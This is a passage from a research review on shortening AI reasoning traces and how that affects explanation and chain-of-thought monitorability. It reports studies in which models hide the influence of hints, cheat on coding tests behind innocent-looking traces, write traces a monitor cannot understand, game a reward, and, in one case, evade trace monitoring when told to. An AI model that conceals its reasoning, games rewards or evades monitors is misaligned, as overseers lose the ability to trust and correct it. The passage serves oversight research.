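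In other traces, the model mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds. The share of such traces rose from 11% to 37% on Qwen3 4B. One included the line "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect".

The second kind may be harder to catch. A search for the word "colleagues" would count that trace as open about the influence, and a hurried reader might too. A very small change in wording can be enough to hide an influence. In the cough example, the model wrote in the full trace that the pharmacist's suspicion "makes me lean further that way". If it had written instead that the pharmacist rightly suspects the tablets, the patient would still know that the model had noted the opinion, but she would take the opinion for independent support and could not tell that it had helped to decide the answer.

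Some training also made the models' answers more likely to change in response to a cue. The medical cue about what doctors most often diagnose changed about 25 of every 100 answers from the original Olmo3 7B, and about 39 after training with the Kimi penalty. The monitorability score doesn't reflect this increase, because it measures how much of an influence the trace reveals, regardless of the influence's size. If a monitor catches 80% of affected answers in both cases, it misses about five per 100 total answers before training and about eight afterwards. The influence of user preferences shrank wherever it changed noticeably.

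### Deleting steps and rewriting them

The reward methods don't specify what a model should leave out, but counting the words that disappear gives some clues. *ExpThink* (2026), which uses another length-based reward, counted signs of hesitation and changes of direction, including "wait", "alternatively" and "not sure". These signs fell by 78.8%, while the number of reasoning steps fell by 63.1%, from about 218 to 81, so the remaining steps had about 40% fewer of them on average. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%.

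*ExpThink* interprets this as removing unnecessary hedging and backtracking, and the accuracy figure supports that for the mathematics tested. But a count of "not sure" can't distinguish a needless repetition from the only warning that an answer depends on a guess. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ThinkPrune's output, so pressure to shorten traces may remove expressions of doubt first, whatever the method.

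Other researchers shorten traces by changing how the steps are written. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) describes a tool that marked about half of the steps in human-written worked solutions as compressible. For most of these steps, it recommended merging them with a neighbour rather than deleting them, because they were valid but wordy or split into tiny parts. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) preserves more of the content. It adds single tokens to the model's vocabulary to replace phrases the model often repeats, including stock phrases for checking or changing strategy. Software can then display the full phrases to the reader.

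Both methods can save tokens without removing reasons, so they should harm explanations less than a reward for brevity does. But they save fewer tokens, and *Shorthand for Thought*, which tested only mathematics, reports a loss of accuracy on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Valid ≠ Necessary* checked whether the merged steps led to the same answers, but that would not show whether a merged step had lost a qualification that mattered to a reader.

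### Safety, invented answers and other languages

Shortening can also change what a model does. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models whose reasoning has been shortened with their originals on four tests that efficiency researchers rarely run. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests and measures the share that the model handles safely. AgentHarm contains 176 harmful tasks for agents and measures how much of them the model completes. FaithEval contains questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text, and measures whether the model identifies them as unanswerable or makes something up. Despite its name, it doesn't measure the faithfulness of a trace. MMLU-ProX tests knowledge in 29 languages.

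These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Method | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Accuracy across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| Prompt to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
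| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

L1 made the model clearly less safe and slightly better in other languages. TokenSkip, which deletes individual tokens, harmed the model's performance across languages the most. The ten-point fall on HarmBench is too large to attribute to chance, given 400 requests. The six-point rise on AgentHarm is less certain because its 176 tasks are variations on only 44.

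The effects varied by model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR, L1 barely affected safety, but the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. Tests on Qwen3 8B alone would have suggested a small improvement.

The last row of the table shows Zeng and colleagues' own method. They collected pairs of responses from public datasets in which the shorter response was the better one, and trained the model to prefer it. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, this cut trace length by 19.3% with no loss of accuracy. The HarmBench score fell by 3.8 points, compared with ten or more for L1, and the other scores stayed within a point of the original. Preference training made two other models safer.

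That is encouraging, but the method also shortened the traces less. On the HarmBench requests, the preference-trained model's traces were only 5% shorter than the original's, while L1's were 19% to 26% shorter. On the hard AIME problems, the preference-trained model's traces were 4.5% to 6.7% longer than the original's. TokenSkip is a more interesting comparison because it shortened the HarmBench traces by 27% and lost only 3.5 points of safety.

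Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why shortening traces might make a model less safe. The training that shortens them may overwrite some of what the model learned in safety training, or a short trace may leave the model too little room to consider whether a request is harmful. The second reason, if correct, would matter a great deal for explanation, because the deleted text would have included moral reasoning that a reader could have inspected.

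Their own results favour the first. Thinkless, a method that trains a model to decide when to reason at length, made a small model less safe even though its traces on the harmful requests became 39% longer. Averaging the parameters of DeepSeek's R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with those of another model shortened its traces on those requests by 84%, and its safety score rose from 71.5% to 75.2%. Neither result fits the idea that safety depends on long traces.

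To combine the two goals, Zeng and colleagues propose an efficiency score:

E = (new score / original score)² × √(original length / new length),

where anything above 1 counts as a net benefit. One of their own cases shows how this can mislead. After a pruning method roughly halved the 32-billion-parameter QwQ's traces on HarmBench, its safety score fell from 64.2% to 54.2%. E is (54.2 / 64.2)² × √(1,718 / 847), or about 1.02. The formula counts ten more harmful responses per 100 requests as a slight improvement. Zeng and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the plain differences alongside it.

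All of these tests measure behaviour, so they can't show whether the shortened traces explained the model's answers any worse. A model can refuse a dangerous request and give no usable reason in its trace, or comply and explain its decision perfectly. The results do support the earlier objection to naive truncation, because accuracy in mathematics did not reveal real changes elsewhere.

### Less informative traces at the same length

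Traces may also become less informative as models improve, whether or not anyone penalises their length. OpenAI reported such a decline in GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. The model's system card, a safety report published with it, describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. This suggests that shorter traces alone don't explain the decline, since Astra's traces should then have been about as revealing as Sol's when the two models wrote the same amount.

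Astra is also much better at changing its trace on request. OpenAI gave it more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to modify its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra complied 60.9% of the time when its traces were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. The case for reading a trace rests partly on the idea that a model has to write down what its calculation needs. A model that can change the text on request and still complete its task has more freedom to leave things out.

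Astra sometimes produced far fewer reasoning tokens after researchers told it that they were monitoring its trace. No length penalty required this shortening. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no trace at all and only made tool calls, so a reader would have only the log.

OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and judged Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. A trace that a model could falsify may still be true, and the tests don't show how often Astra's traces mislead people who ask everyday questions.

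OpenAI says monitorability fell because the model became more capable. Its researcher Tomek Korbak denied that changes in architecture were responsible, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. This is surprising because Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. By the argument from opaque serial depth, extra calculation between tokens should let a model do more without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, reports that OpenAI also ruled out direct training pressure on the trace, but objects that the company did not consider the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of how laboratories monitor traces.

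In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI gave a fuller account in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They measured two abilities that should make models harder to monitor, rather than monitorability itself: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how well it can control what it writes in one. Models that had learned to predict text better in pretraining reasoned better without a trace, as did models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

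The finding about architecture seems to conflict with Korbak's statement, though both could be right if the particular changes in Astra had little effect. The study's two measures are also indirect. In separate tests, some models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Even so, the trend has continued. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

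Cost can drive both this trend and deliberate shortening. Inc. Russia describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computation. A company that answers millions of questions therefore has a financial reason to choose the stronger model with the less readable trace, even if it never penalizes length in training.

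### Which explanations survive which kind of shortening

Moderate shortening makes it only a little harder for a reader to tell whether an outside suggestion swayed the answer. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests, serious losses began only when L1 limited the models' reasoning to a small fraction of its usual length, and only for the medical cues. Kaufmann and colleagues' prediction therefore holds for extreme shortening but fails for much of the range that developers would use.

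For predicting the model's next answer, the choice of method matters more. L1 reduced the gain in eight of nine settings. The Kimi penalty helped one model and hurt two. ThinkPrune did the least harm, with no significant loss in two models and a loss of under four points in the third. This may be partly because it shortened traces less, and partly because its reward does not push a response to get shorter once it is within the limit. Whichever method they choose, developers should ask the shortened model the same questions several times, because a model can do well on an accuracy test and still be so unstable that its explanations are useless.

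The patient with the cough instead wanted the trace to show her the assumption about dates, the alternatives and the doubt. No experiment has directly measured whether these survive shortening, for example by giving people the long and short versions of a trace and asking them questions like hers. The counts of hesitation words suggest that they may not, though methods that merge or re-encode steps look safer. Any damage may also be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that further training made compressed traces more monitorable again.

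All the direct evidence on how shortening affects explanation comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which were trained to be brief on mathematics problems and then tested on short questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered testing agents with hidden objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough. The small-model results may be too optimistic for the largest models. When a small model drops a step it needs, its accuracy falls, and the reward for correct answers trains it to write the step again. A model that can do the same step without writing it loses no accuracy by leaving it out, so even a mild length penalty could remove it. If OpenAI is right that better models do more reasoning without writing it down, readers should lose more to length penalties with each generation. The developers of those models could check this by running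 both tests before and after they shorten the traces, but outsiders can't because the companies don't release the raw text.

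## Whether a summary or separate explanation can replace the trace

Shorter traces are a problem for readers only if readers depend on them. Suppose a model could reason in whatever form took the least computation, even in internal numbers that nobody can read, and the user received a separate text written to explain the answer. Engineers could then cut traces as far as accuracy allowed, and sceptics would no longer worry about people misreading them. The Arizona State University researchers who asked people to rate different explanations recommended separating reasoning from explanation in a similar way.

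The difficulty with replacing the trace is that the writer of a post-hoc explanation may have only the question and the answer, while a summariser can work from the trace itself. Some researchers instead keep the trace as the explanation and try to make it easier to use by changing how software displays it or how the model writes it.

### Summaries

A summary reduces what the user reads but not what the model generates. In the earlier pricing example, a 4,000-token trace and a 300-token answer cost $0.086. If a second model adds a 200-token summary at the same price, the total rises to $0.09, though the user reads about 150 words instead of 3,000. Shortening the trace to 1,000 tokens first would bring the total down to $0.03, but the summariser would then have to omit or guess any reason lost from the trace, and the user couldn't tell a guess from something the trace contained.

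A summariser can also drop reasons that the trace does contain. There seems to be no published test of whether summaries in commercial products keep the decisive steps, so it is unclear how often this happens. What a summary keeps depends heavily on the summariser's instructions. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) gives the prompt used to summarise a trace one segment at a time. The summariser is told to state the segment's most important conclusion, with any equations or values, and to leave out introductory phrases. These instructions are sensible for keeping track of a calculation, but applied to the trace about the cough, they would probably produce "The most likely cause is lisinopril" and omit the assumption about when the patient started the tablets.

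Researchers could test summaries by adapting a method from work on compression. In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model has to answer from a shortened trace with almost no room for further reasoning, and its accuracy with the full trace serves as the upper limit. The same test would catch the misleading summary in Lyon. Given only the hotels' details and the line "Comparing hotels by price and distance from the station", a model would choose Hotel A, which was both cheaper and nearer, instead of Hotel B. That mismatch would show that the summary left out a reason. But a summary that just named Hotel B would pass, so the test would need to exclude summaries that give away the answer.

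Even a good summary is hard to check by itself. *ReTrace* argues that summarising "collapses provenance", meaning the reader can no longer connect a claim to the passage it came from. Summaries also showed no advantage over full traces in the exam experiment.

### Explanations written afterwards

A post-hoc explanation can be short, clear and easy to produce. It is also the only text available if the model reasons without words. Text addressed to the user can even aid prediction more than the trace does, as it did for the Qwen 3 models in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

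That result doesn't show that such explanations identify what caused the answer, because explanations from other models helped almost as much. A model with no access to the original reasoning can only argue for the answer. A patient might find that argument useful when deciding whether to accept the advice, but she couldn't learn from it whether her pharmacist's opinion had influenced the advice.

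A model can write a better explanation if it still has its trace, but it may leave out information that the trace contains. In Young's experiments, for example, the answers showed signs of the planted hint much less often than the traces did.

Text written before the answer can also justify a decision the model has already made. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) examines this possibility by treating each sentence before the answer as a separate unit of reasoning. If a model has settled on its answer by the third sentence, the remaining sentences may only defend it, as Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions. The order still matters, because only sentences written before the answer can affect it.

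Users can test a post-hoc explanation by changing the fact it cites and asking again. If the booking assistant says it chose Hotel B for its price, the traveller can repeat the request with the price raised to €119. If the assistant still recommends Hotel B, price probably wasn't the deciding factor. This works even when there is no readable trace, but each check requires another answer, and a model that answers inconsistently has to be checked several times. Few travellers would bother, though a company auditing the assistant could automate the checks.

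### An interactive display

Software can instead keep the whole trace and add summaries to help people navigate it. *ReTrace* splits a trace from DeepSeek-R1 into numbered lines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then groups neighbouring lines into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. Gemini also writes a one-sentence summary of each phase and of the smaller groups within it. Gemini may describe a passage wrongly, but a user can click through the summaries to the original lines and check.

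The researchers tested two layouts, one with nested blocks and one with a timeline. Eighteen people, 11 of them from computer science and engineering, each read three traces, on a school maths problem, a history passage and a logic puzzle. They saw one trace as plain text and one in each layout, and answered questions about how the model had solved the problem. The figures below are medians, except for the counts.

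| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participant's summary of the strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Identified when the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Error in estimating the share spent on checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
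| Judged the answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The blocks significantly reduced workload, and all but one participant preferred a visual layout to plain text. The most striking result, on the share of checking, is weak evidence of understanding because both layouts displayed that share. The layouts didn't make participants significantly faster, perhaps because participants spent time exploring them.

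Some participants were surprised by how much of the text was rechecking, which made up 65% of the steps in the maths trace and 88% in the history passage trace. One noticed that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. A display like this could help a doctor skip the repetition and find the doubt on the eighth page.

The study doesn't show whether the display would help her reject bad advice. Its problems were easy enough that nearly everyone judged the answers correctly from plain text, which left no room for improvement. The display also can't make an unfaithful trace faithful, and the researchers make no claim about how well the trace matches the model's internal process.

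### Steps written for the user

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) changes how the model writes its reasoning as well as how that reasoning is displayed. The prompt contains one worked example in which tags mark each part of the reasoning as a fact, a question, a goal, a premise, a partial result or the final result. Every step has to repeat the information it needs, so that a user can check it without remembering the rest. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. If the user corrects a step, the model keeps everything before it and redoes what follows.

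The new format didn't reduce accuracy on GSM8K. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.9% of the problems with it and 95.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But the model's average output grew from 345 tokens to 1,089, partly because it added tags and partly because it repeated context.

In an online experiment, 80 people checked four answers from this model, two right and two wrong. Thirty-seven saw the new format and 43 saw ordinary reasoning:

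| Measure | New format | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

The improvements in ease and usefulness were statistically significant, but the differences in trust, judgment and correction were not. Judgment and correction were worse with the new format. The correction figures cover only people who recognised at least one wrong answer, which was 13 of the 37 with the new format (35%) and 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning (56%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the new format may have made mistakes harder to spot. Schröppel suggests that the new format's extra length may have cancelled out the benefits of its structure.

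People in both groups rated their trust in the system at about 6 out of 7, although half of its answers were wrong. As in the exam experiment, an explanation that people found helpful didn't make them better at judging the answers. Developers who choose between formats by asking users which they prefer could easily pick the less useful one.

### Training the model to write a structured trace

Sun and colleagues trained their ReFIne models to write the sections described earlier, from a restatement of the problem to a self-assessment.

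Qwen3 8B first wrote these sections one at a time for 10,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept about 8,000 examples with correct answers for the models to imitate. Because they had removed the wrong answers, most of the confidence scores were high, so they adjusted the scores to include more low ones. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems, many of which Qwen3 8B had failed to solve, with

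reward = ¼ × (correctness + format + references + confidence).

Correctness and format each count as 1 or 0. The model gets a third of a point under references for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in its reasoning. If p is the stated confidence divided by 10, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence part is

1 − (p − c)².

An answer given with a confidence of 8 out of 10 scores 0.96 if it is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a confidence of 2 scores 0.96, so the model scores higher by reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

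For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained ordinary models on the same amount of data and rewarded them only for correct answers. They then added a line to each test question in which a professor gave the answer. The table shows how often the trace acknowledged this hint when it had turned a wrong answer into a right one:

| Test | Ordinary 4B | ReFIne 4B | Ordinary 8B | ReFIne 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
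| AIME | 49% | 96% | 66% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 91% | 82% | 86% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 93% | 78% | 93% |
| GSM8K | 72% | 98% | 89% | 97% |

A list of facts probably encourages the model to write down everything in the question, including the professor's opinion. That helps a reader, but the model could still present its derivation as if it had reached the answer independently, like the medical traces in which colleagues "correctly" identified the diagnosis. These hints also pointed to the right answer, whereas the earlier experiments mostly tested misleading hints.

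There is better evidence that the model uses the sections to work out its answer, not just to present it to the reader. When Sun and colleagues corrupted the restatement, facts or plan, accuracy fell sharply.

The confidence scores were informative but far from perfect. On GSM8K, the 8B ReFIne model scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 48% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ordinary model did slightly better (72% against 68%), but it gave a score for only 29% of its answers, while ReFIne almost always gave one.

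Accuracy was similar to that of the ordinary models, and the two larger models produced shorter traces than their ordinary counterparts, although nothing in the reward favoured brevity. The study did not test whether people judge answers better with these traces, and Schröppel's results are a reason not to assume that they would.

### Rewarding traces that reveal the output

Sun and colleagues decided in advance what a trace should contain. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, instead reward any text that makes the model's output easier to predict. They measure this with mutual information, which here means how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the question.

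To estimate this, the model writes several traces and outputs for the same question. For an output o with its own trace r, the reward is

log P(o | q, r) − log (average of P(o | q, r′) over all the sampled traces r′),

divided by the length of the output. Suppose the medical assistant writes four traces. One of them leads it to recommend an X-ray, and that recommendation has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the recommendation had a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the reward would be 0, because the trace would make no difference to what a reader expected.

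The method doesn't need examples of good or bad explanations. But when the model would give the same output after any of its traces, the method scores a revealing trace no higher than an empty one.

Anwar and colleagues first used the information reward to stop traces from deteriorating. In one experiment, a small Qwen model could succeed at programming tasks by writing code that passed only the tests it had seen. When another model read its traces and penalised signs of cheating, the Qwen model learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking traces. With the reward added, it unlearned the cheating. An AI judge's rating of how completely the traces covered the reasoning rose from 1.67 to 2.60 out of 4.

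### Recovering what compression removed

In a follow-up, Bakker and Anwar used the reward to repair traces that had already deteriorated. They gave every trace in the most informative quarter the same reward, so that training concentrated on the rest. They also penalised changes in which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages the model from giving its words new private meanings.

They began by training gpt-oss-120b with a length penalty on GPQA questions, and then applied their method. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the traces from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, and the researchers combined the two ratings into one score. These are the results for the most compressed version, with the scores after repair worked out from the share of the loss recovered:

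| Test | Original score | After compression | After repair | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 24% | 73% |

The method recovers some of the lost monitorability while keeping most of the savings, and it transfers to subjects outside its training. But Bakker and Anwar's claim to recover "most or all" of the loss is too strong for the last two tests. Halfway through compression, the model had scored 3.91 on MMLU-Pro and 3.73 on the AIME, so stopping there would have done as well or better on both, though presumably with smaller savings.

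The repaired traces are also longer than the compressed ones, and *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the repaired models generally recovered a larger share of the lost score than of the removed length.

These scores don't show what information a patient would get back. A judge might give full marks for coverage to a trace that left out asthma and acid reflux, because the assistant could reach its advice about lisinopril without mentioning either.

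The repair can change the model's behaviour as well as its trace. Bakker and Anwar call it "revelation" when the model behaves as before but its trace now exposes the strategy, and "replacement" when both change. They also tested the repair on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. Afterwards, cheating fell from 86% to 27% of attempts, and the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1% to 37%. The model was safer, but its traces still didn't reveal most of the remaining cheating.

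### Limits of the information reward

Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace can help a monitor only if it carries information about the output, but that carrying such information is not enough. The trace might reveal a feature of the output other than the one the monitor needs, or it might be in a code that only the model can decode.

They produced such a code in one run. A small model had to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. In one of the five runs with the information reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote clear traces. In three, it partly succeeded at both aims, for instance by writing mistakes into its trace and ignoring them when it answered. In the fifth, it wrote traces that the monitor couldn't understand. These had the highest mutual information, though the model became very bad at the equations.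 The penalty in the later method should discourage this, but the researchers accept that no training objective can guarantee against manipulation.

A model could also raise its score by copying its answer into the trace. When Anwar and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b how the reward worked and how to exploit it, the share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 26%. The copying barely increased the reward, and an AI judge found deliberate attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of traces.

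The method's most important limit for explanation is that its analysis covers features of the output, such as whether a program cheats. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the analysis also applies to features of the process that produced the output. The traveller can already see that the assistant chose Hotel B. She wants to know about the instruction that led to the choice, and a trace can be enough to predict "Hotel B" perfectly without mentioning that instruction.

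A higher monitorability score does not necessarily mean that the answer depends more on the trace, either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise monitorability without a special reward, apparently by making the model's responses narrower and more predictable. In the more monitorable models, the answer's attention, the mechanism through which the model uses earlier text, went more to the question and often less to the trace. Attention is only indirect evidence of what an answer depends on, but if the trace were becoming a better record of what caused the answer, one would expect attention to the trace to increase.

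### Costs and evidence compared

| Option | Tokens generated | Text the user reads | Link to the cause of the answer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Full trace plus summary | Short | At best, what the trace states | No direct test of which reasons survive |
| Explanation written afterwards | Answer plus a short text, after reasoning in any form | Short | None guaranteed | Helps models predict answers, but another model's explanation helps almost as much |
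| Interactive display (*ReTrace*) | Full trace plus labels and summaries | Short, with the full trace on request | Same as the trace | 18 people: less effort, no gain in judging answers |
| Steps written for the user (Schröppel) | About three times as many as ordinary reasoning | Long, in separate steps | Same as the trace | 80 people: better ratings, no gain in judging answers |
| Trained structure (Sun and colleagues) | Similar or slightly fewer | Full trace in sections | Acknowledges hints more often; sections affect accuracy | Small models, mostly on mathematics |
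| Information reward (Bakker and Anwar) | More than the compressed trace, fewer than the original | Partly restored trace | Trace helps predict the output, not necessarily its cause | AI judge's ratings of one large model |

Some of these options would work well together. A developer could train a model to list its facts and doubts, discourage it from dropping informative text as its traces got shorter, and show users a summary linked to the original lines. The patient could then read two sentences about her cough and click on "assumes you started the tablets first" to see where it came from. She would need access to the trace itself. *ReTrace* used DeepSeek-R1 because it was one of the few models that gave access to its traces.
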